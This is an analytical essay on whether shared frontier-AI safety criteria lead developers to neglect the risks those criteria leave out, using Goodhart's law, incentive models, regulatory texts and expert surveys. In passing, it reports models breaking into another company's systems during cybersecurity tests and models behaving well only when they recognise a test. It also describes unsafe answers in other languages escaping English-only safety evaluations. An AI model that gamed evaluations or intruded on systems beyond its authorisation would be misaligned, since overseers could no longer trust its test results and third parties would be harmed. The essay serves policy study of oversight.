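# Do shared AI safety criteria lead developers to neglect the risks they leave out?

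## The claim and the terms it uses

Regulators, state institutes and independent testers check the safety work of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and many of these checkers look for the same few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyber-attacks. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* gives two examples of how widely AI harms vary. In July 2026, advanced OpenAI models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. Six months earlier, Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, had agreed to settle a wrongful-death lawsuit from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son used the chatbot heavily and died by suicide.

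The usual lists of AI dangers include hacking, but the effect of a chatbot on a child who uses it heavily fits those lists less easily. One argument holds that the lists themselves lead companies to put their safety effort into the dangers outsiders check, and too little into those nobody checks. Domino and Weedon (2026) make a broad version of this argument in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, where they write that human choices about what to name and measure shape which harms get priority and which have to wait. The argument has five premises.

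1. Overseers, meaning the regulators, state institutes, auditors and independent evaluators that check a developer's safety work from outside, use shared criteria: the same or nearly the same risk categories, tests and thresholds.
2. The shared criteria omit risks that matter.
3. Developers direct their safety effort to what overseers check.
4. This leaves the omitted risks with less effort than they would otherwise get.
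5. Because overseers share the criteria, the shortfall is the same across the industry.

Some of these premises are harder to check than others. Reading laws and company documents can more or less settle premise 1. It can also settle premise 2 if people agree about which risks matter, but they often do not. Premise 3 concerns staff, money and computing time inside companies, which outsiders see only in part.

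Premise 4 is the hardest to support, and it does not follow from premise 3. A developer might hire fifty people to run the tests that overseers ask for and keep everyone else on their current work. Its effort would then be weighted heavily toward what overseers check, but the omitted risks would get as much work as before. Premise 5 depends on premise 4 and adds that developers all have the same gap, much as carmakers who design for one crash test may all overlook the same kind of collision. An industry can also share a gap for reasons unrelated to overseers, for instance because no customer will pay to close it.

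### Developers, overseers and their lists

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each of these three has published a safety framework, a document setting out which severe risks the company tracks, how it tests for them and what it does at each threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework date from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024. According to *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an article on the anonymous and openly critical blog The AI Downside, the thresholds mainly concern bioweapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs its own evaluations and can revise the framework at will.

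A framework is a developer's own list, while an overseer's criteria come from outside, and each can influence the other. If a regulator copied its categories from the frameworks, a close match between the official list and a company's staffing might show only that the company's existing interests had become official. Such a match is weak evidence for premise 3, which requires that developers' effort follow the list.

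A listed risk is one that overseers name and check under the shared criteria, and any other risk is unlisted. The distinction is less clear when overseers name a risk but have no usable test for it, because a developer then gains little credit from them for working on it.

### Goodhart's law and what the slogan leaves out

The usual account of why checks misfire comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to adopt monetary targets. Each country chose the measure of the quantity of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and its central bank tried to control the growth of that measure, expecting inflation to move with it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and at a conference in Sydney that year the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once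 an authority puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode, he describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The observation was still a good one. The oil shock, the property boom and the volatile interest rates of 1973–74 might have upset any monetary relationship, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports later supporting evidence from Andersen (1985), who compared several measures of money across a range of developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones.

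Part of this pattern would appear even if nobody had reacted to the targets. When a central bank picks the measure with the best record, some of that record is due to luck, which does not last. But people also react, Goodhart explains, because a new control gives them a reason to change their behaviour to meet the target. He adds that the authorities, having set a target, want to show success and may ignore manipulation they notice. An AI overseer that has announced a threshold faces the same temptation.

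In the same decade, the American social scientist Donald Campbell made a wider claim in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979). He argued that the more weight decision-makers give to a quantitative social indicator, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His examples show both effects. Some police departments, under pressure over the share of crimes they solved, delayed recording complaints until they had solved the cases, which made the figure unreliable. In an employment office, managers rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, so staff focused on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed the service.

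Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. The employment office example is still the better guide to AI oversight, because the office's count of placements may have been accurate even though the work had shifted from one group of people to another.

Most people quote Strathern's (1997) wording of the idea rather than either man's own: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording fits Campbell's example of police departments but doesn't cover his example of an employment office.

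*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) also focuses on the measure. It defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and permits whatever scores at or above a cutoff c on M. The paper distinguishes four ways in which the relationship between M and G can collapse.

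- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for lucky ones, as a university does when it admits the top scorers in a single exam.
- Extremal: the proxy worked in the ordinary range and fails at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- Causal: the regulator's own action breaks the link, as when a planner uses wind speeds to site windmills and then builds so many that they slow the wind.
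- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the proxy, as in the story (of doubtful truth) that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The regressional effect is the only one that no choice of measure can avoid. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and the error averages zero. A system that scores ten points above average is then expected to be only five points better than average, with error accounting for the other five.

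In all four variants, a score stops tracking what it was meant to measure. Suppose a test for biological-weapons risk has none of these problems. It measures the risk without error at every level, and nobody can cheat it. A developer works hard to reduce the risk, and the score correctly reflects the fall. But to staff this work, the developer took people from a team that studied how its chatbot affects children. The claim about shared criteria concerns this neglect of a risk the test leaves out, which can happen even when the test has no faults, so showing that the tests are accurate does not answer it.

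One can stretch Goodhart's law to cover this case by taking G to be safety as a whole. The score on listed risks is then a proxy for total safety, and it becomes a worse proxy when developers shift effort away from other risks. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar mistake by regulators, in which a goal has several causes and the metric relates to only some of them. In their treatment, though, the omitted causes mainly add error to the estimate, and would do so even if no developer had ever read the list. The claim is the stronger one that developers work less on the omitted risks because the list exists.

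The stretched version also points toward the wrong fixes. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a shorter essay about AI systems that pursue a metric, advises against optimising a fixed metric without limit. It recommends either limiting the optimisation or using a metric that adapts under oversight. That is sensible advice for a test that is losing its value, but a test for biological weapons that adapts every month still doesn't cover the risks chatbots pose to children.

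### Gaming, decay and neglect

An overseer cannot tell from a good score alone what lies behind it. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, set out the possibilities in a study of the targets the British government set for the English health service in the early 2000s. They argue that setting targets means using part of an organisation's work to represent the whole. Some of the work falls outside the government's priorities. Within those priorities, some work has good measures, some has poor ones, and some has no usable data.

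Bevan and Hood list four possible explanations for a hospital's report that it has met its targets. The hospital may be doing well in both its measured and unmeasured work. It may have done the measured work well but let other work become unacceptably poor. It may have met the targets in ways that conflict with their purpose. Or it may have missed the targets and manipulated data to hide it. A government that does not know how honest its managers are cannot tell from the report which explanation is true.

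Bevan and Hood use "gaming" broadly enough to include lower performance where no target applies. A narrower definition is better for AI oversight, because gaming, decay and neglect call for different remedies. Gaming here means that a party scores well on a check without reducing the risk the overseer wants the check to track. Decay is a change in the check itself, whose scores carry less and less information about the risk, whoever is at fault. Neglect concerns risks that no check covers, and writers on public-service indicators call it tunnel vision. Gaming produces decay if enough developers do it. Neglect can occur without either, even when developers earn honest scores on excellent tests.

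An overseer can respond to gaming with surprise inspections or tests that are harder to recognise, and to decay with a new test. Neither response helps with neglect. To address that, someone has to add the missing risks to the list or reward work on them in some other way.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a useful test case for these distinctions. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that the company was cheating on emissions tests with software that detected when a test was under way and altered the car's performance until it was over. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco use the case in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* as a warning about AI evaluation. It is a good warning, but it is about gaming. The agency already had emissions on its list and was checking them, so a longer list of pollutants would not have caught the software.

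A risk counts as listed if the check is meant to limit it, even if the test samples it badly. Volkswagen's emissions on the road were therefore a listed risk, because the agency tested cars in order to limit what they emit in use. If only behaviour under test conditions counted, almost any gaming could be redescribed as neglect of an unlisted risk. The same rule applies to an AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Gasser and colleagues point out that models can adapt to test conditions without any human directing them to, which makes it harder to say who is to blame, but the risk is still listed.

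OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that the training data had accidentally included several standard benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions. Gasser and colleagues note similar contamination around Llama 2, a model from Meta. Some of the later gains on public leaderboards reflected real improvement, while others reflected little more than familiarity with the questions. This is decay, because the scores did not show which gains were real. These benchmarks tested ability, but a fixed set of prompts for testing safeguards can decay in the same way once developers train against it. A developer who put the questions in the training data on purpose would be gaming the benchmark, though the resulting score might look identical from outside.

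Last, a developer may ignore an unlisted risk because the risk is trivial. Suppose its chatbot sometimes gives the wrong release year for a film. No overseer checks for this and no safety team works on it. That is reasonable, because safety staff are scarce and spreading them evenly over every conceivable fault would protect people badly. The lack of a team for an unlisted risk therefore supports the claim only once someone has shown that the risk matters, which premise 2 addresses. People will disagree about that in the important cases. A developer may sincerely consider a risk minor when its critics consider it grave, and the lack of a team doesn't show who is right.

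### Three meanings of "less attention"

People who say that unlisted risks get less attention may mean less than listed risks get, less than the same risks would get if the criteria did not exist, or less than their severity warrants. It is easy to switch between these comparisons within a sentence, and much of the confusion about the claim seems to come from doing so.

A hypothetical developer has thirty people working on listed risks and ten working on one unlisted risk. That split alone does not show whether the criteria did any harm. The answer depends on how many people would work on the unlisted risk if overseers had no list, a figure that does not appear in the company's accounts. If the figure is fifteen, the criteria have taken five people away from that risk. If it is ten, they have taken no one away, and all the additional work on listed risks has come from new hiring. If it is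 six, the criteria have added four people, perhaps because they led the company to take safety more seriously in general.

Whether an unlisted risk gets enough attention depends on its severity as well as on how many people work on it. Suppose ten people do. If the risk warrants twenty, ten is too few, even if only six would have worked on it without the criteria. If it warrants three, ten is more than enough, even if the criteria reduced the number from fifteen.

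Of the three comparisons, only the one with a world without the criteria describes an effect of the criteria, and it is the one made in premise 4. A fall in work on unlisted risks caused by rewards for work on listed ones is called crowding out. The comparison with listed risks describes how effort is distributed, which may have many causes. The comparison with severity is a judgement about what companies ought to do, and they can fall short even if no overseer has influenced them. To show that the criteria do damage, a critic must show both that they reduced work on a risk and that this work is now less than the risk warrants.

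Effort is also only an indirect measure of protection. Work on a listed risk may reduce an unlisted one as a by-product (spillover). A developer's system for spotting customers who plan cyber-attacks might also spot some who plan fraud, so protection against fraud could improve even as the fraud team shrank. Premise 4, which is about effort, would then be true, but the worry behind it would be misplaced.

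The evidence people cite most readily tends to concern the distribution of resources and attention. Gasser and colleagues describe a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government standards body, which found that testing before release had grown sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped. Far more resources and attention went to testing. This is a real imbalance between stages of oversight, but it does not show that testing caused monitoring to lag. The same report found that methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring were still at an early stage. Monitoring might lag simply because it is harder, and it might lag just as far if nobody tested models before release.

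The Character.ai settlement has a similar limit. It is an agreement to end a lawsuit over a terrible harm, and it doesn't show how many people at either company would have worked on the safety of young users under different official criteria. It also shows that people other than overseers can make a developer pay attention, since a wrongful-death suit gives a company a reason to work on an unlisted risk. Premise 3 is therefore less secure where such suits are likely.

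To establish crowding out, researchers need a comparison with developers, or with a period, that the criteria did not reach. Bevan and Hood had a natural experiment, because England published performance ratings for its health organisations and attached sanctions to them, while the other countries of the United Kingdom did not. Frontier AI offers much less, partly because of premise 1. The more fully overseers share their criteria, the fewer developers remain outside them. A comparison with the time before the criteria is not much better, since the models, the companies and their budgets have all changed at the same time. A narrower comparison, close to the one Goodhart noticed in 1975, is still possible. When overseers add a risk to the list, researchers can track work on the risks still off it over the following months.

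## What the shared criteria for frontier AI cover and leave out

Overseers have no single official list of frontier AI risks, but the documents they work from overlap a good deal. The most detailed is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter names four risks that every company signing the Code must assess.

- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
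- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

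The main American texts come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. Ziosi (2026) reports in *Trust but Verify* that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. SB 53 has a severity floor, the minimum harm, in deaths or money, that a risk must threaten before the law covers it. Developers revise their own frameworks often, so the date of each edition matters.

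| Document | Risks named, and severity floor where there is one | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation. No floor in deaths or money. | Voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act, which the Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | CBRN weapons; cyber-attacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control. Floor: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. | In force since January 2026 |
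| New York, RAISE Act | In the text the legislature passed in 2025: CBRN weapons; crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Floor: 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the law closer to California's. | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A framework similar to California's, which inspired it. | State legislation |
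| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by models; automated AI research. | Company policy |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber-attacks; AI self-improvement. Floor: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. | Company policy |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that undermine human control. No single figure. | Company policy |

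### Where the lists agree

The criteria overlap most on chemical and biological weapons, which the EU Code, the California law and all three companies cover. Each also covers some way that humans could lose control of AI development, but the terms differ. Anthropic refers to sabotage, OpenAI to self-improvement, and the California law to evading control.

Criteria with the same label can cover different risks. The EU's definition of cyber offence includes making attacks easier for malicious people. California's law counts a cyber-attack only when the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs a model step by step therefore fits the EU's definition but does not clearly fit California's. Anthropic's February 2026 edition has no separate threshold for cyber-attacks.

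The documents differ more on manipulation. The EU and Google DeepMind include it in their lists but California does not, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

The criteria differ most in their severity floors, the minimum harm that brings a risk into scope. An AI-assisted biological attack that killed 200 people would be well above California's floor but far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Premise 1 therefore holds for a core of risk categories, less well for their definitions, and poorly for their severity floors.

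Some of the agreement comes from borrowing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote a sample safety framework for a hypothetical developer. Its list of unacceptable risks contains only the EU's four risks. METR drew mainly on a draft of the Code, and secondarily on a survey of what existing company policies have in common. The EU's drafters took international approaches into account when they chose the four risks.

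California's law links the two kinds of list more closely by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to Ziosi, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and then has government bodies verify their claims. An official who checks a developer against its own framework is using criteria the developer helped to write.

### Shared names, few shared tests

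Overseers can agree on the name of a risk without having a common way to measure it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the EU Code six benchmarks covered. Leading developers commonly used five of them, and the sixth was a newer set of expert-written questions. More than half of the 194,955 questions came from MMLU, which has exam-style questions on 57 subjects, and another 30% came from BBQ, which tests for social bias.

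The Code describes capabilities and tendencies that can lead to systemic risk, such as the ability to deceive people or a tendency to invent facts. Prandi and colleagues condensed these into 22 categories and had a language model label every question with the categories it tested. They chose this model from several because its labels best matched those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

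By this count, 104,640 questions tested for hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact, and 56,249 tested for discriminatory bias. Only 31 concerned offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research.

The totals for two of the four named risks overstate coverage. Prandi and colleagues assigned 171,846 questions, or 88.2% of the corpus, to harmful manipulation, but their mapping placed hallucination and bias under that heading, and only 642 questions tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Of the 844 questions they assigned to loss of control, 813 fell under misalignment with human intent, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories.

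These were mostly general-purpose benchmarks designed for purposes other than compliance with the Code. Developers also run specialised tests. The company documents that Prandi and colleagues reviewed show OpenAI and Anthropic using SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which were not in the corpus. A count of zero for loss of control therefore does not mean that no developer tests for it.

In 2025 the widely used public tests concentrated on bias and hallucination, neither of which is among the Code's four named risks. This fits poorly with the idea that developers simply measure what the law lists. The benchmarks are older than the final Code, so they cannot show how developers responded to it, but they do show that a common list of risks can exist for some time before common tests for those risks do.

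### How open the European list is

Defenders of the Code can object to premise 2 on the grounds that the Code's list of risks is not closed. Besides assessing the four named risks, a signatory must look for others by, in the European Commission's text, "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". The signatory starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples that include public mental health, privacy, the environment, economic security and concentration of power. It must also consider past incidents, what it has learned from monitoring its models after release, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office.

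The company then decides which of these risks are systemic, using three essential characteristics set out in the Code. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. The company treats a risk with all three characteristics much like the four named risks. It writes scenarios for how the harm could happen, evaluates the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

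The requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities can exclude many risks. For example, a child might become dependent on a chatbot. Public mental health is one of the Code's examples, so the developer has to consider this risk. But a child might become just as dependent on a much weaker model, so the developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and take it off the list. The experts who chaired the drafting favour this kind of narrow reading. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they suggested that the Commission clarify that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

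The standard for accepting a risk is also looser for risks outside the named four. For each named risk, a company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This is reasonable, since it is hard to imagine a capability scale for concentration of power, but it leaves the AI Office with less to check.

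An open list also depends on somebody noticing what is missing. The chairs warned that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of scanning frontier developments and working out what they meant for the Office's work. They recommended a foresight unit and regular reviews of the Code, such as every two years.

The objection is partly right about what the criteria say. A signatory has to consider concentration of power, but it doesn't have to conclude that its model poses that risk, and neither California's law nor any of the three company frameworks names that risk. Whether a duty to consider a risk changes what developers do is a separate question.

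### Four ways a risk can fall outside

Adding categories to a list does not close every gap. Even when a list has the right category, it may exclude a harm as too small, place the check for it at the wrong stage, or leave out some of the people the model affects.

California's severity floor excludes some harms that fall within the listed categories. Suppose a model running without supervision tricks 100,000 people out of $3,000 each. California's list includes theft by false pretences when a model commits it unsupervised, but the total loss of $300 million is below the $1 billion floor. Even if the loss were $3 billion, a developer could argue that it came from 100,000 incidents, while the law counts harm from a single incident. Floors of this sort cover sudden disasters better than harm that builds up from many small cases.

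Lawmakers have a good reason to set a minimum level of harm, because without one a law on catastrophic risk would apply to every fault in every product. Harms below that level may also fall under other laws. Fraud is a crime whatever the tool, and the EU Code says that other EU legislation complements it. A risk that these documents leave out may therefore still be covered by other laws, although a frontier developer's safety team may not work on it.

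Shared criteria can cover a kind of harm after a model's release but not before it. Most of the lists include cyber-attacks, but OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A check that covers only what customers can do with a released product would come too late to prevent such an attack.

The size of this gap varies between documents. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The EU Code covers the whole life of a model, including development before release, but during training a company can rely on lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, which need not meet the Code's standards of rigour. It must carry out the full assessment at least before it puts the model on the market. A model that is dangerous to test could therefore cause harm while only the lighter evaluations are required.

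Gaps in the population a test covers are harder to spot, because the test may work perfectly for everyone it includes. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares the problem to that of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. The calibration was sound for the people in the sample but did not reveal errors for anyone else. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

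Gaikwad suspected a similar problem in AI safety tests written in English. He gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One program translated the requests and another labelled the answers safe or unsafe. He then dropped the 25 requests about copyright because they turned out to measure ability rather than safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

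That left 75 requests in each language. In English, none drew an unsafe answer, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have found no failures. Across the other five languages, 35 of 375 requests (9.3%) drew unsafe answers, with between five and eight in each language.

The samples are too small to support much more than that. Zero out of 75 in English is compatible with a true rate of a few per cent. Gaikwad reports that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013), but the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests in five languages, so they are not fully independent. Some of the difference may come from errors in translation or labelling. The 24% rate for one group of Yoruba prompts comes from six answers that no Yoruba speaker checked. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, which seems right. It shows that a test can miss unsafe answers in other languages,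 but it included no frontier models and cannot establish how common the problem is in them.

An earlier study reported a much higher rate, 79%, for attacks on GPT-4 in late 2023. Gaikwad considers the lower figure consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training, though the two studies used different models. If he is right, developers have worked on this problem after release without a list requiring it. He doubts that such fixes reach everyone equally, because AI incident databases draw mostly on English-language news.

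### How serious the missing categories are

Critics usually have in mind the last kind of gap, a missing category. It matters for premise 2 only if the missing risk is serious. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

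For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice. The first time, they assumed that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks, and the second time that both would make practical, cost-effective efforts. These were the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario:

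| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures | In the shared criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Yes |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | No |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Partly |

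"Dangerous capabilities" here means abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-replication, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race among developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates power and resources in the hands of those who own or control it. The shared criteria only partly cover false information, because Saeri and colleagues define it as inadvertent, while the EU's manipulation category concerns strategic distortion.

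These percentages summarise the opinions of specialists in AI risk who have no record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues do. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so different groups rated different risks. Of the 272 experts, 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation and 68 in competitive dynamics. The scale also treats very different outcomes as equally severe. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with a hundred million deaths rather than one million.

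All the experts, whatever their expertise, were also asked which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyber-attacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%. The high rating for power centralisation was therefore not confined to people who specialise in it.

Supporters of the current lists can reasonably reply that safety staff are scarce, so a short list may be right if it covers the worst risks. The Delphi results partly support this, since dangerous capabilities and weapons had the highest estimated chances of catastrophe and both are central to the shared criteria.

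But the drop from listed to unlisted risks is small. The estimate for power centralisation (12 to 25%) is only three points below that for weapons and cyber-attacks (15 to 28%), and the margins of error overlap widely. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new measures are taken. If those judgements are roughly right, a list of three or four categories leaves out several risks about as large as the ones it includes.

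Whether a risk belongs on a list for developers also depends on whether they can do anything about it, not only on how severe it is. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well any countermeasure would work. Competitive dynamics is poorly suited to testing because it is more a cause of other harms than a harm in itself, and no evaluation of a single model would reveal a race between companies. A developer that slowed down alone might also fall behind. Leaving this risk off a list of things to test for is defensible, even if it is as grave as the experts think.

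Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on individual models cannot resolve the market forces behind power centralisation, which call for competition policy and labour protections. Yet their experts rated general-purpose developers as highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all of the 24 risks, and developers do seem able to address part of this one. A company could test whether its model would help a small group seize control of a government, and could limit who inside the company can secretly change the model's instructions. Of all the omissions, this one best supports premise 2, because experts rate the risk about as severe as the listed ones and developers could work on at least some of it.

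## When rewarding work on one risk reduces work on another

Premise 4 is that unlisted risks, such as AI helping a small group seize a government, would get more work if the shared criteria did not exist. The usual reason to expect this is that work on listed risks uses up resources that work on unlisted ones needs, such as skilled staff, computing time or senior managers' attention.

Economists call this a multitasking problem. It arises when someone has several duties and whoever sets the rewards can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard model. Its first example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills, while nobody tests curiosity or creative thinking.

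### One task with a score and one without

In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into task 1 (t₁) and task 2 (t₂). This effort has a personal cost to the worker, C(t₁, t₂), and brings the employer a benefit, B(t₁, t₂). The employer sees a score for task 1, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error that averages zero, but sees no score for task 2. The employer pays the worker a fixed wage plus α₁ for each point of the score.

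The worker adds effort to task 1 until the burden of one more unit equals the pay for it, α₁. Effort on task 2 earns nothing, so the worker stops when one more unit would start to be a burden. The worker still puts some effort into task 2, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a financial reason.

Suppose the employer now raises α₁. The worker does more of task 1, and if this makes task 2 more tiring, cuts back on task 2. The best reward has to allow for that loss:

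α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

- B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast the cost of another unit of each task rises as the worker does more of it.
- C₁₂ is how much one more unit of either task adds to the cost of another unit of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for effort and negative when they support each other.
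- r is the worker's aversion to risk.
- σ₁² is the variance of the random error in the score.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how many units of task 2 the worker drops for each unit added to task 1. Multiplying it by B₂ gives the value of the lost work, so the numerator is the gain on task 1 minus the loss on task 2. The denominator reduces the reward when the score is noisy, because noise makes pay uncertain and a cautious worker wants compensation for that.

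As a made-up example, suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 10, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and the score has no error. If the tasks are unrelated (C₁₂ = 0), the best reward for task 1 is 10, the full value of the work. If they compete (C₁₂ = 0.5), it falls to 5, and if they support each other (C₁₂ = −0.5), it rises to 15. If the tasks compete and task 2 is worth 25 per unit instead of 10, the best reward is −2.5, so the employer would do best to discourage task 1 even though it is useful.

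In frontier AI, the overseer corresponds to the employer and the developer to the worker. The reward is whatever the developer gains from a better result on a listed risk, such as easier approval, a lower chance of a fine or a better reputation. This does not mean that listed risks deserve less protection. An overseer who pushes harder on a listed risk should account for the work lost on other risks, and can push harder still where the two kinds of work support each other, as when a system for spotting cyber-attackers makes it easier to look for fraud.

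In the extreme case, it is best to offer no bonus for the work that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the contractor finds an hour of either equally tiring, then with any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor will put all their effort into finishing on time. The homeowner gets nothing of value, because in this example a job done with no care is worthless to them. Under a fixed wage, the contractor still works up to a point and is willing to divide the hours as the homeowner asks, having no reason to prefer one task.

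The contractor's case rests on strong assumptions, not all of which hold for AI oversight. Work that makes a model less useful to bioweapon builders is valuable even if the developer does nothing about children's dependence on chatbots. A developer's managers also have their own preferences, so removing the reward for work on the listed risks would not lead them to divide staff among risks the way an overseer wants.

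In later lecture slides, Holmstrom (2018) says a task can be encouraged by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. At a talk reported by MIT Sloan, the business school, he put the second approach as "Don't incentivize competing tasks". His examples include the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which he attributes to excessive rewards for output at the expense of safety. In that case production competed with safety, whereas the claim about shared criteria concerns competition between two kinds of safety work. This is harder for outsiders to notice because the company may be spending more on safety overall.

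Employers can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is better to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, even when the two are equally able. A developer can likewise assign listed risks to one team and unlisted risks to another, which stops individual staff from shifting toward the work that earns credit. But managers still decide how large each team is, so the two kinds of work may compete for the company's budget instead of for staff time.

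### Dividing 100 units of effort

A small example shows how much the result depends on that budget. A developer has 100 units of effort to divide between one listed and one unlisted risk. Protection against each risk equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so 25 units give 5 points of protection and 100 units give only 10. The developer earns a reward for each point and picks the split that earns the most. Overseers reward only points on the listed risk, so any reward for the unlisted one comes from elsewhere, such as customers or the courts.

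If the two rewards are equal, the developer splits its effort 50/50, and each risk gets 7.1 points of protection, or 14.1 in total. Suppose overseers then triple the reward for the listed risk. With square-root returns, the best ratio of effort is the square of the ratio of rewards, so the developer shifts to a nine-to-one split, or 90/10. Protection against the listed risk rises to 9.5, but protection against the unlisted risk falls to 3.2, which lowers the total to 12.6.

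That fall in the total depends on treating the two risks as equally grave. If the listed risk is three times as grave, 90/10 is the best possible split, and the higher reward has corrected an earlier mistake. Work on the unlisted risk has still been crowded out, dropping from 50 units to 10, but this has done no harm on balance.

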